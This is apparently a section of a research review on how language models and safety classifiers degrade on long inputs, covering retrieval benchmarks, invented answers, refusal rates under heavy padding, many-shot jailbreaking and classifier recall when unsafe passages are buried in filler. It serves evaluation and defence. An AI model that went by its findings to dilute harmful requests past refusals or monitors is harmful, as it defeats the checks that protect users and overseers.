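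The evidence that BlockSearch's collapse also affects large models is weaker. Gollapudi and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their measurements on a second model, but that model was even smaller, with 360 million parameters. They also gave the search task to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose internal workings outsiders can't examine. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000, while the standard retriever's fell almost as much, from 95.5% to 20.2%. The growing number of near misses could therefore account for most of Gemini's decline without any dilution, although the researchers take the decline as a sign that the problem is general.

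We also can't assume that leading models would fail at the same lengths as these small models. BlockSearch trained on collections of about 25,000 tokens, while developers of leading models may train on sequences of up to a million. In models that select parts of the text before applying the softmax, such as DeepSeek-V4, an evaluator would also have to check whether the model selected the relevant passage. The developer of a closed model could make all these measurements and share them with outside evaluators.

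The choice of task also limits what these experiments show about safety. Their prompts ask for a specific piece of information, which gives the retrieval heads something to match. A standing instruction, such as a rule against giving medical dosages, has to influence the reply even when the user's question doesn't mention it. The model can also follow the rule without copying its words into the answer, so a score based on copying could miss the heads that help it comply.

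## Controlled tests of ability at increasing length

Outsiders can't record the attention weights of a closed model, but they can give it the same task with texts of different lengths and count its correct answers. Keeping the task the same is difficult because a longer text usually contains more passages that resemble the relevant one and often requires more work. A drop in the score between 5,000 and 500,000 tokens can therefore have several causes.

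### From one needle to many

Greg Kamradt published the original needle test in 2023, hiding a sentence in a long series of essays. Leading models soon scored almost perfectly. Hong, Troynikov and Huber object in *Context Rot* that the test question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can find it by matching words.

NoLiMa (2025) removes most of the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, while the hidden sentence mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Accuracy on such questions falls markedly as the text grows. The model also has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. According to Hong and colleagues, 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require such outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge as well as the ability to find the sentence. Missing knowledge would lower scores at every length,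 though, so it can't explain the decline by itself.

Other researchers varied the position of the relevant passage. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models of the time made less use of a passage in the middle of the input than of one near the start or end. That result may no longer hold for simple lookups. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 and earlier with the passage in 11 different positions and found no notable difference. But when they had models copy a long series of words, the models reproduced an odd word in the right place more often if it came early.

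A single-needle test also contains no similar passages that the model could mistake for the needle. MRCR, which dates from 2024 and has a 2025 version by OpenAI, hides several similar passages in one long conversation. The user might ask for a poem about the sea eight times, and the model must then reproduce the third. A model that finds all eight poems but can't tell them apart would be right 12.5% of the time.

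RULER (2024) added tasks in which the model has to follow a chain of references or combine information from the whole text (aggregation). Roig notes in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) that many models advertised as handling 32,000 tokens or more did poorly at that length. By 2026, RULER's aggregation tasks had become too easy for leading models, so *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with harder ones from a newer benchmark, OOLONG.

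GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests multi-step reasoning. The model reads a list of links between points in a network and has to report, for example, all points reachable from a given start in a certain number of steps. Hong and colleagues point out that the only way to lengthen this test is to enlarge the network, which also makes the search harder. GraphWalks can show that a model handles large networks, but if the model fails, we can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was the length of the input or the difficulty of the search.

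### The "context rot" report

Hong, Troynikov and Huber work at Chroma, which sells software for retrieving relevant passages from large collections and so benefits if customers conclude that models shouldn't read everything at once. Its July 2025 report was still influential, and "context rot" became a common name for the decline in performance on long inputs. The researchers published their code so that others could repeat the tests. Their 18 models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

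One experiment used eight hidden sentences that answered the same question, some closely resembling the question and others vaguer. The filler was checked to make sure that nothing in it answered the question. In short inputs, the better models could find even the vague sentences. As the filler grew, accuracy fell faster for the vague sentences than for the clear ones, although the question and answer had not changed.

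The researchers then added distractors, passages on the same topic that don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer. Both count as errors, though a confident wrong answer would usually do more harm to a user.

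Hong and colleagues also shuffled the sentences in the filler. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with coherent essays of the same length. The researchers can't explain the result, but it shows that performance depends on more than the number of tokens, because both versions contained the same sentences.

A more realistic test used LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All models did better with the relevant parts alone. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although both dates were there. The comparison is useful to anyone deciding whether to give a model the whole history, but it doesn't isolate the effect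 of length, because the full history also adds distractors and requires the model to search.

In the last experiment, which required no search, the models had to copy up to 10,000 words, all identical except one, and the researchers measured how far each copy differed from the original. All models got worse with length. Some stopped early, some repeated the word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text. The output grows with the input, and one counting error may make everything after it wrong, so the task tests long answers as much as long inputs.

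### Invented answers at up to 200,000 tokens

A model may find every fact in a text and still make up facts that aren't there. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, tested this on 35 open models, using 172 billion tokens. He filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then used fixed templates to generate documents from it, so he knew the correct answer to every question without relying on human annotators or another model. Some questions were about things that appeared in none of the documents, so any specific answer to them was made up.

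At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.2% of these questions, and the median model invented answers to about 25%. At 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.5's rate was 3.2%. Roig tested only 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and all of them invented answers to at least 10% of the questions. GLM 4.5 wasn't among them because its context window is too short, so part of the rise in the lowest rate comes from the change in the models tested.

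Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem. Qwen3-Next's rate rose only from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 8.0% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000. GLM 4.6 also began at 7.0%, but rose to 13.8% and then 69.5% at the same lengths. A few models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, invented fewer answers at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but their overall accuracy fell. These rates are best cases, because Roig tried four settings for randomness and selected the best for each model and length.

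Models that are about equally good at finding facts can differ widely in how often they invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about single documents correctly, about the same as GLM 4.5 Air. But it invented answers to 50% of the questions about things not in the text, compared with 3% for GLM 4.5 Air. A test that only asks about facts in the text would therefore rate the two models about equally.

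Roig's longer inputs also contain more documents, and so more people and organisations that a model could confuse with the missing one. Questions that require combining several documents became harder for the same reason. Qwen3-Coder-480B's accuracy on these questions fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000, while its accuracy on questions about a single document fell from 93% to 82%.

### Effective context length

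The effective context length is the longest input at which a model still meets a given pass mark on a given task. It is often far shorter than the context window. The table below applies four pass marks to Roig's results at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. A dash means the model failed even at 32,000.

| Model | At least 90% correct | At least 80% correct | At least 60% correct | Under 10% invented |
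|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 32,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 | – |
| GLM 4.6 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 32,000 |
| GLM 4.7 | – | 128,000 | 128,000 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | – | 32,000 | – |

Qwen3-Next's effective length is 32,000 tokens if the pass mark is 90%, but at least 200,000 if it is 80%. Llama 4 Scout reaches 60% only at 32,000 tokens, about 0.3% of its 10-million-token window.

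A pass mark can also be relative, such as 90% of the model's own score on short inputs. This isolates the decline in score as inputs get longer, but it makes weak models look better than they are. Llama 3.2 1B went from 25% correct at 32,000 tokens to 29% at 128,000, so it would pass any such test at 128,000 despite getting most answers wrong.

The task matters at least as much. Of the models that Roig tested at all three lengths, Qwen3-Next lost the least accuracy. In ATLAS, which uses different tasks, a version of the same model ranked 22nd out of 26 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

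### Different abilities decline at different rates

Huang and colleagues at Meituan and Fudan University built ATLAS to measure abilities separately at eight fixed lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. The three basic tasks are MRCR with eight needles, aggregation and GraphWalks. Four others are closer to practical use: finding documents that answer a question, learning from labelled examples, understanding code, and remembering a conversation.

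For each task, they draw a curve through the scores and calculate its average height. If $s_i$ is the score at length $\ell_i$, and the lengths run from $\ell_0$ to $\ell_n$, the result is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s_i+s_{i+1}}{2}$$

Long inputs count for most of this average, because each step covers twice as many tokens as the one before. The last step, from 512,000 tokens to a million, makes up half the range, while the step from 8,000 to 16,000 makes up less than 1%.

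When Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128,000 tokens to a million, the average score for finding documents fell by more than 40% for several models. GPT-5.2's fell from 74.9 to 30.5, and its MRCR average fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but it still scored 98.0 on learning from examples. GLM-5's score fell by 81% on finding documents and did not fall on learning from examples. One likely reason is that extra length adds irrelevant documents when the task is to find documents, but adds labelled examples, which can help, when the task is to learn from them.

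Scores on one task can also predict scores on another poorly. At 128,000 tokens, models' rankings on MRCR were almost uncorrelated with their rankings on code (0.07). GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic tasks and twelfth on the practical ones, while Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on the basic tasks and sixth on the practical ones.

When an ATLAS input was too long for a model, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of the text and scored the answer as usual. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what the model can do with a million tokens, but a low score may reflect missing text instead of poor use of the text the model received. Claude Opus 4.5's combined score fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, and GLM-4.7's fell from 30.1 to 7.0. The researchers acknowledge that such sudden drops combine the effects of model weakness and of inputs too long for the context window.

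### Current frontier models

The next table gives the averages for the three basic ATLAS tasks. We calculated the last column from the other two, given that lengths above 128,000 tokens make up about 88% of the full range.

| Model | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 8,000 to 1 million | Implied average from 128,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 76 |
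| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 | 53 |

These models score within seven points of each other up to 128,000 tokens, but differ by 24 points at longer lengths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too close to rank, since each average has a margin of error of about two points.

The scores depend heavily on the version of the test. DeepSeek reported 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MRCR at a million tokens, while the model's average across all lengths in ATLAS is 49.7. ATLAS uses only the version with eight needles and accepts only exact matches, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

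Newer models do better, at least at finding passages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a context window of a million tokens according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The programmer Simon Willison reports on his weblog that it scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to a million. At least one model can therefore pick one passage out of eight similar ones in inputs of up to a million tokens.

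Success on MRCR doesn't show that Astra can aggregate information from a million tokens, reason over it or avoid inventing missing facts, since other models' abilities declined at very different rates as inputs got longer. The scores also come from OpenAI's own benchmark. Outside testers could check them with new conversations that have the same structure but different wording.

### What longer training windows cost

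Developers can improve performance on long inputs by training on longer texts, but this may weaken other abilities. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books. They varied only the training window, which is the length of text the model saw at one time. Scores on tests of language understanding and factual knowledge rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. Text prediction was best with a window of about 8,192 tokens.

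They suggest that a model benefits less from storing a fact in its parameters if it can usually read the fact in the text. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3 models to answer questions, each with eight documents attached, and varied how many came from the right subject area. Training with more relevant documents made the models better at using helpful documents, but worse at answering without documents and more easily misled by false ones.

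The first experiment used small models and short test questions, so the best window may partly reflect the length of the questions, as Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Developers usually lengthen the window only late in training, as DeepSeek did with V4, which may avoid some of the loss. But Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that the long-context versions of two released models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, did worse on standard short tests than the short-context versions. So an evaluator can't assume that a model with a longer window is at least as good at everything else.

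### Does length itself do harm?

Most of the declines described so far have two possible explanations. Length itself may impair the model's performance, for instance through attention dilution or unfamiliar positions. Or longer inputs may bring more distractors and harder tasks, which would also lower the accuracy of a person or a search engine. The second explanation clearly accounts for some of the results. In the BlockSearch experiment, a standard retriever that processes each document separately also lost most of its accuracy as the collection grew.

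Using naturally long texts avoids artificial filler. In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reading questions about uncut texts of many lengths. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. Scores stayed around 0.56 up to about 52,000 tokens (40% of the model's context window), but fell to 0.30 at about 65,000.

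Wang and colleagues consider this stronger evidence for an effect of length than a test with padding. But texts of different natural lengths also differ in other ways. Their short texts come from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and their long ones from NarrativeQA, which uses whole stories. The sharp drop falls within NarrativeQA, so the switch between datasets can't explain it. However, NarrativeQA contains both film scripts and books, and books tend to be longer, so the longer texts may also have been of a different kind.

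Another approach is to keep the question and the relevant passage the same and add irrelevant text. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) did this with inputs of 256 to 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SQuAD fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%, a difference that could largely be due to chance with 200 questions. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5%.

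Dhara and Sheth conclude that multi-step reasoning is more vulnerable to irrelevant text. That may be true, but their design allows another explanation. They kept a passage of at most 256 tokens that contained the answer, which may have left out other facts a HotpotQA question requires. In the shortest inputs, the model had only this passage and could often guess the answer from it. The longest inputs added seven times as much text from other questions, which introduced wrong candidates. Even these inputs were only 2,048 tokens, about 0.2% of GPT-4.1's window, so a decline at this length is unlikely to have much to do with long contexts.

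*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that input length itself harms performance. The study tested five models, some open and some closed, on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within their context windows. The loss was similar when the researchers put all the evidence directly before the question, so neither failed retrieval nor distance from the evidence can explain it.

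The researchers also found that the model did better when told to recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. This suggests that finding information and working with it can fail separately, as the measurements of retrieval heads in *DySCO* also indicated.

A tester can compare the two explanations directly by keeping the length fixed and changing the filler. Liu did this in the secret-code experiment, where competing sentences hurt performance far more than neutral filler, though some of the competing sentences contradicted the correct one. Hong and colleagues describe a similar result from Latent List, a 2024 test in which a model works out the result of a fixed number of changes to a list. Extra operations that cancelled each other out hurt performance more than extra commands that only printed something.

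Varying both length and competition is more informative still. Hong and colleagues tested each length with zero, one and four distractors. Accuracy fell with length even without distractors, so competition wasn't the whole cause. But the same distractors reduced accuracy more in longer inputs, so the two effects aren't simply additive.

Both explanations are therefore partly right, and how much each matters depends on the task. Neutral filler did little harm even to a small model when it had to look up a clearly worded fact. GPT-6 Astra can find one of several similar passages in very long inputs. But when models from 2025 or earlier had to calculate or write code using information from the input, length alone made them perform substantially worse.

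Newer models that reason before they answer may avoid some of this loss, because they can write out the evidence without a special instruction. In ATLAS, 11 of the 15 reasoning models lost less than a quarter of their combined score when the range extended to a million tokens, while models without reasoning lost between 20% and 61%. But the two groups also differ in training and size. The true losses on long inputs are larger than these figures, because a third of the combined score comes from tests that Huang and colleagues didn't lengthen. A direct test would run the same model with and without reasoning, on the same evidence and with neutral filler.

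## Controlled tests of refusals and safety classifiers on long inputs

A model should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, however long its input is. Many developers also run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, to catch what the main model lets through. Researchers have tested both models and classifiers by lengthening their inputs, much as they do in tests of ability. The results are harder to interpret than those of ability tests, because a model that can no longer carry out any task also does little harm.

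### Refusals with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In December 2025, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues reported in *When Refusals Fail* how padding affects agents. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless multi-step tasks that a model carries out with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. They chose the easiest version of its 44 tasks, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so that failures would more likely come from the padding than from the task. A fixed checklist scored how much of each task the model completed, and a second language model judged whether it had refused.

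The padding came in four types: random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. The researchers placed it before or after the task description.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% when 200,000 random tokens followed the task. With only 44 tasks, the 40% rate could be off by 15 points in either direction, but chance can't explain a rise this large. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80%. Hadeliya and colleagues put its rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10% in their abstract, but at half the original rate in their results section, which would be about 40%. The fall is large in either case.

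The other two models changed less. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate fell slightly with up to 50,000 tokens of padding and rose sharply as the input approached the limit of its context window.

### Falling ability and changing refusal

Both models also got much worse at harmless tasks, so these figures don't show that long inputs made GPT-4.1-nano safer or Grok 4 Fast more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks had fallen from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's had fallen to zero, though its advertised window is 2 million tokens.

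The score on harmful tasks depends on both refusal and ability. If refused tasks earn nothing, then roughly

$$\text{harm score} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{score on attempted tasks}$$

For GPT-4.1-nano, the share of harmful tasks attempted fell from 95% to 60%, which alone would reduce the harm score to 63% of its original value. If the model's ability on harmful tasks also halved, as it did on harmless ones, the score would fall to 32%, which is close to the drop to about a third that Hadeliya and colleagues found. This calculation is rough because a model can earn partial credit before it refuses, but it suggests that the loss of ability reduced the harm score at least as much as the extra refusals did.

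Grok 4 Fast's results could be misread in the opposite way. It refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but it also couldn't finish a single harmless task, so it was unlikely to finish many harmful ones. Some of its replies may have counted as "not refused" only because the model had lost track of the task. The drop in refusals still matters, because a later model that lost its refusals in the same way but kept its ability at that length would do real harm. A test that reported only the current model's harm score would miss this risk.

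A rise in refusals can also be misleading. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of GPT-4.1-nano's refusals. After 200,000 random tokens, a model may refuse because it can't make sense of the input. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, and completed even fewer tasks, so its refusal rate didn't move in one direction as the text grew.

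In a small share of cases, the agent called at least one tool before refusing. Long padding raised the proportion of these delayed refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for a victim's address and then declines to write a threatening letter counts as having refused, even though it has completed part of the harmful task.

The main results come from tests with random tokens placed after the task, which few users would do. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast performed better on harmful tasks when the padding came first, which is closer to a long history followed by a new request. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the padding was fiction and lowest when it described other tasks. This fits the finding from ability tests that competing text lowers performance more than neutral filler. Hadeliya and colleagues also accessed most of the models through an intermediary service, which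 may apply its own safety filters.

### Harmful requests about long documents

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary situation, in which a user supplies a document and asks for something harmful based on it. Workers collected web pages on subjects such as identity theft or self-harm and wrote three instructions for each, for example to summarise ways of obtaining personal information for illegal use. The researchers kept the one most likely to produce an unsafe reply, so the absolute scores are probably lower than for typical harmful requests. The final set has 1,543 cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words.

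Of 16 models from 2024, only Anthropic's two Claude 3.5 models gave safe replies in more than 55% of cases when the instruction came with a document. All 16 did better without the document, but their scores without it did not reliably predict their scores with it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ranked second among the eight open models without documents and second to last with them.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. Without the document, one safe reply was enough. The third column below shows the square of the short score, which is the long score we would expect if the document had no effect and the two replies were independent.

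| Model | Safe without document | Expected from the scoring rule alone | Safe with document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 81% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.3% | 60% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 52% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55% | 13.4% |

In practice, two replies to the same request tend to agree, so the rule probably causes a smaller drop than this. It could still explain most of the decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but not the drop of about 61 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

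Two smaller experiments separated the effect of the document's subject from that of its length. In the first, four models received the same instructions with no document, random words, a document on another subject or the original document. All four models were least safe with the original document. The subject made much less difference to the two Llama models than to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The second experiment used long documents cut down to their most relevant paragraphs. The safety of the Llama models declined steadily as the document grew from 100 words to more than 8,000. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. For these two models, a few hundred words about the harmful subject caused most of the decline, so it would be misleading to call the result a failure of long-context safety. Even the longest documents were short by current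 standards, and we can't infer from the benchmark what happens at 500,000 tokens.

Safety also depended on the form of the request. With documents, models responded safely in 46% of cases when the instruction was a question and 24% when it was a request for a rewrite. Lu and colleagues tried adding a safety reminder to the prompt for four models. It helped all four, but a large gap between short and long inputs remained.

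Fu, Shahgir and colleagues found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) that models also refuse harmful requests more reliably when the text states them outright than when they have to infer them from scattered passages. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues described an attack that can weaken the effect of safety training by filling the prompt with a long series of examples, each showing an assistant that complies with a harmful request.

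### Safety classifiers on texts of up to 32,000 words

A safety classifier could catch some of these failures, but only if it also works on long text. In August 2026, *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested this on 13 open models, two of which have both a strict and a loose setting, making 15 classifiers in total.

Their test works like a needle test. They took short prompts and replies, already labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of the shortest input and 0.3% of the longest. The classifier had to give the whole input the label of the hidden passage. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier labels unsafe, and safe recall is the share of safe inputs that it labels safe.

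Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points from the shortest to the longest inputs, while safe recall rose by 1.3. The table shows seven of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
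| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

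Average safe recall stayed nearly constant as inputs grew longer, but recall rose in 11 of the 15 classifiers and fell in the other four. It rose in the 11 because they increasingly labelled everything safe. ShieldGemma reached 100% at 16,000 words by never flagging an input as unsafe, so its score does not show that it can recognise safe text. The four classifiers whose recall fell all sometimes failed to give a readable verdict on the longest inputs, including WildGuard on 40% of them and NemotronGuardV3 on 36%.

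Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable verdict as wrong, so an unreadable verdict on an unsafe text counts as a miss. A company that blocked every text with an unreadable verdict would miss fewer unsafe texts than these figures suggest, but would also block many harmless ones.

Performance declined much sooner in some classifiers than in others. At 4,096 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, PolyGuard and the strict Qwen3Guard had lost no more than eight points, while LlamaGuard3 had lost 40 and WildGuard 73. A small model can therefore handle several thousand words if its design and training suit the task. But at the longest setting, even the best classifier, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, missed almost a third of the unsafe passages.

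Classifiers also did better when the passage was at the start or end of the prompt. For prompts of 16,000 words, the difference from the middle positions averaged 31 points. Related filler improved detection by about 2 to 4 points. In LongSafety, however, related documents made the main models less safe, so the same long document can make an unsafe reply more likely and also help a classifier detect a problem.

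### The repeated-passage control

The longer inputs contain more words than the short ones, and the unsafe passage makes up a smaller share of them. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs without filler, repeating the unsafe passage until the text reached the required length. If length itself were the problem, classifiers should do as badly on 32,768 words of repeated unsafe text as on 32,768 words containing a single unsafe passage.

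Average recall fell much less on the repeated passages (from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 points) than with filler (from 76.0% to 25.1%, a loss of 51). Length by itself therefore seems to explain about a third of the decline with filler, and the falling share of unsafe text the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest causes for the 18-point loss such as limited context windows and unfamiliar positions. An input of 32,768 words is about 43,000 tokens, which may be more than some of these models can handle.

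The control is a good test of whether length alone can cause the failure, but it changes more than the share of unsafe text. Five hundred copies of a threat are stronger evidence of harm than one copy, and 30,000 words of encyclopedia text are themselves a sign that a document is harmless. Chen and colleagues strengthened this second effect by removing any Wikipedia passage that at least one of a group of classifiers from the same list flagged as unsafe.

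When real conversations replaced the Wikipedia text as filler, the average recall of six classifiers still fell by 41 points. It fell by 35 points with computer code and 33 points with Chinese text.

### From attention to score to verdict

Chen and colleagues examined six of the classifiers, all with full attention, to see how filler leads to a wrong verdict. These classifiers read the text and then predict a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". At the last token before the verdict, the researchers measured the attention weight on the unsafe passage and the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". They also recorded the verdict, which is an alarm when the difference in scores is positive.

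With filler, the average attention weight on the passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value, the difference in scores shrank in all six classifiers, and recall fell. With repeated passages, attention weight didn't fall and scores didn't generally drop. The dilution theorem predicts the fall in attention weight with filler, but the fall was smaller than simple proportion would give. The text grew 128-fold while attention weight fell by a factor of only 3 to 5, so some heads continued to pick out the passage.

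All three measurements change with length, so they would be correlated even if none caused another. After Chen and colleagues controlled for length, attention weight still correlated with the difference in scores (0.65), and the difference in scores still correlated with recall (0.83). These correlations come from 48 averages across only six models, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't prove causation.

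Experiments that hide part of the input provide better evidence. On inputs of 8,000 words or more, the six classifiers caught 47.8% of unsafe passages. They caught 70.2% when the researchers hid everything except the passage and the standard instructions. When the researchers left only an equal amount of filler visible, the classifiers still labelled 24.0% of the inputs "unsafe". This suggests that many "unsafe" labels don't depend on the unsafe passage, so recall alone overstates how well a classifier recognises harm.

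The researchers also identified the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the passage than to the filler. Multiplying those heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads did not help. These heads contribute to the verdict, but the gain is small next to the 51 points lost, so diluted attention in them can explain only part of the loss.

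### Checking text in chunks

If an unsafe passage is hard to detect because it makes up so little of the text, the obvious fix is to give the classifier less text at a time. In chunked checking, a program splits the input into pieces of, for example, 256 words, runs the classifier on each piece and flags the input if any piece looks unsafe. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's parameters.

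Chen and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. On texts of 32,768 words, splitting the input into 256-word chunks raised the average F1 of six classifiers from 40 to 78, nearly the level they reached on short texts. A version that chose the chunk size based on the input's length was tested on two sets of long attack prompts, and it raised recall from 74% to 100% on one and from 65% to 81% on the other. Neither set contained harmless prompts, so these tests couldn't measure false alarms.

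False alarms are the main cost. Each extra chunk is another opportunity to be wrong. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless text of $N$ chunks with probability

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If $f$ is 1%, a text of 64 chunks has a 47% chance of a false alarm. In the experiment, using 512-word chunks produced false alarms on 14% of the shortest safe inputs and 35% of the longest. With 64-word chunks, the rate on the longest inputs was 75%.

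The chosen chunk sizes and an initial check of the whole text limited the average false-alarm rate across all lengths to 29%, compared with 17% without chunking. Many of the safe passages came from benchmarks of harmless text designed to look harmful, so everyday text might cause fewer false alarms. But the filler had already passed several classifiers, so unscreened documents of the same length might cause more. Because harmful requests are rare in practice, even a much lower rate could produce far more false alarms than real ones.

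The method also takes more computation. For the longest inputs, the classifiers processed almost three times as many tokens as in a single check, because they first read the whole text and then every chunk with its own copy of the instructions. Another method, which lowers the softmax temperature in the selected heads, processed at most 1.8 times as many tokens and raised fewer false alarms (22%). But it improved F1 less and works only on models whose parameters are available.

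Chunking can't help when no single chunk is harmful. If someone spreads the parts of a harmful request across a long document, as in the attacks that Fu and colleagues studied, each chunk may seem harmless. The classifier then has to connect distant passages, and chunking prevents this.

### Classifiers on prompts of up to a million tokens

Larger models can do far better than the classifiers in LongGuard. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers hid these requests in large collections of code, either at the start, at the end or just before the last part. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

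One study compared three Gemini models, each prompted for a verdict, against probes that read the internal vectors of the model being protected. The probes need far less additional computation because that model computes these vectors anyway.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
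| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro missed no more of the long attacks than of the short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the long ones. The comparison is imperfect because the long and short sets contained different requests. A request for an attack may also be easier to spot in code than an unsafe passage is in ordinary conversation. But the results show that some language models can still detect harmful requests in very long prompts.

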